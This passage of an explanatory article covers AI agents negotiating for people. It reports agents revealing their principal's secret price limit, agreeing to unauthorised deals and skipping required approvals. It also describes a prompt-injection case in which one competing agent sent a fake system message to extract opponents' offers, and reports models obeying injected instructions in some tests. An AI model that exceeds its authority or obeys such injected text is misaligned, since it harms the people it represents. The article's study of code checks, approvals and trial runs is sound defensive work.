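A careful rule-based program averaged 0.70 on this scale. When Liu added one sentence that revealed its limit, the average fell to zero. For two language models, adding the same sentence lowered the surplus by about 0.3 in cases where they would otherwise have kept the limit secret and reached a deal. The loss is probably smaller in practice for now, because the scripted opponent always exploited a revealed limit and current models often fail to.

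Telling the agent to behave better didn't help much. For Qwen3.5 9B, a checklist of its duties made no significant difference. More elaborate instructions reduced violations, but the model's agreement rate fell from 59% to 26% of cases, and it was fully faithful less often. A check written in ordinary code, which blocked any deal the principal hadn't authorised, removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. The check didn't stop the model from revealing the limit, because it didn't examine the messages.

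These results suggest keeping the true limit out of the prompt. The principal in the internet dispute could have told her agent to aim for $165 and used code to reject any deal below $145. The agent couldn't have revealed her limit because it wouldn't have known it. Liu didn't test this arrangement, and an agent that doesn't know the limit may waste time on deals that the code will reject.

Secrecy is also the best protection against prompt injection, in which the other side hides instructions in its messages. One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition by Vaccaro and colleagues sent what looked like a system message asking its opponents to list their offers, from opening to final. When models in Liu's tests received injected instructions, they obeyed them 5 to 57% of the time.

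### Approvals and trial runs

People can also keep the final decision themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes three roles for a model: an adviser proposes moves for a person to decide on, a coach comments on the person's own proposals, and a delegate decides alone. An adviser isn't automatically safer, since some models that were generous with their own money advised people to offer almost nothing.

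Many people want something between these options. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do for them, recommends letting users hand over the work but set points where the agent must ask for approval. There should be few of these points because, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, people sometimes stop paying attention when an agent asks too often. The company's coding product now lets users approve a whole plan at the start. In a negotiation, users could approve the opening offer, the target and the issues on which the agent may give way. Agents skipped a required approval in 2 to 23% of cases in Liu's tests, so the code should enforce these approvals too.

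Preparation may also help. The competition's overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to work through its role, its priorities and when to walk away before each negotiation. Its success is encouraging, but one winning prompt isn't enough to tell which instructions mattered.

Finally, the principal can test the agent in a practice negotiation. The trial should use the same model, role, system prompt and language as the real negotiation, because earlier experiments found that changing any of these can change the result. Liu's tests were only in English, so a model that did well in them may do worse in Gujarati. No study has shown that people who test their agents this way get better deals, but an English trial would have missed the differences that appeared in Korean and Punjabi.

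A principal would need about 60 practice negotiations in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in agreement as large as Gemini's between English and Korean, and about 200 for a gap the size of Qwen's. That is feasible for a company that negotiates thousands of contracts, but someone selling a bicycle will have to rely on published tests.
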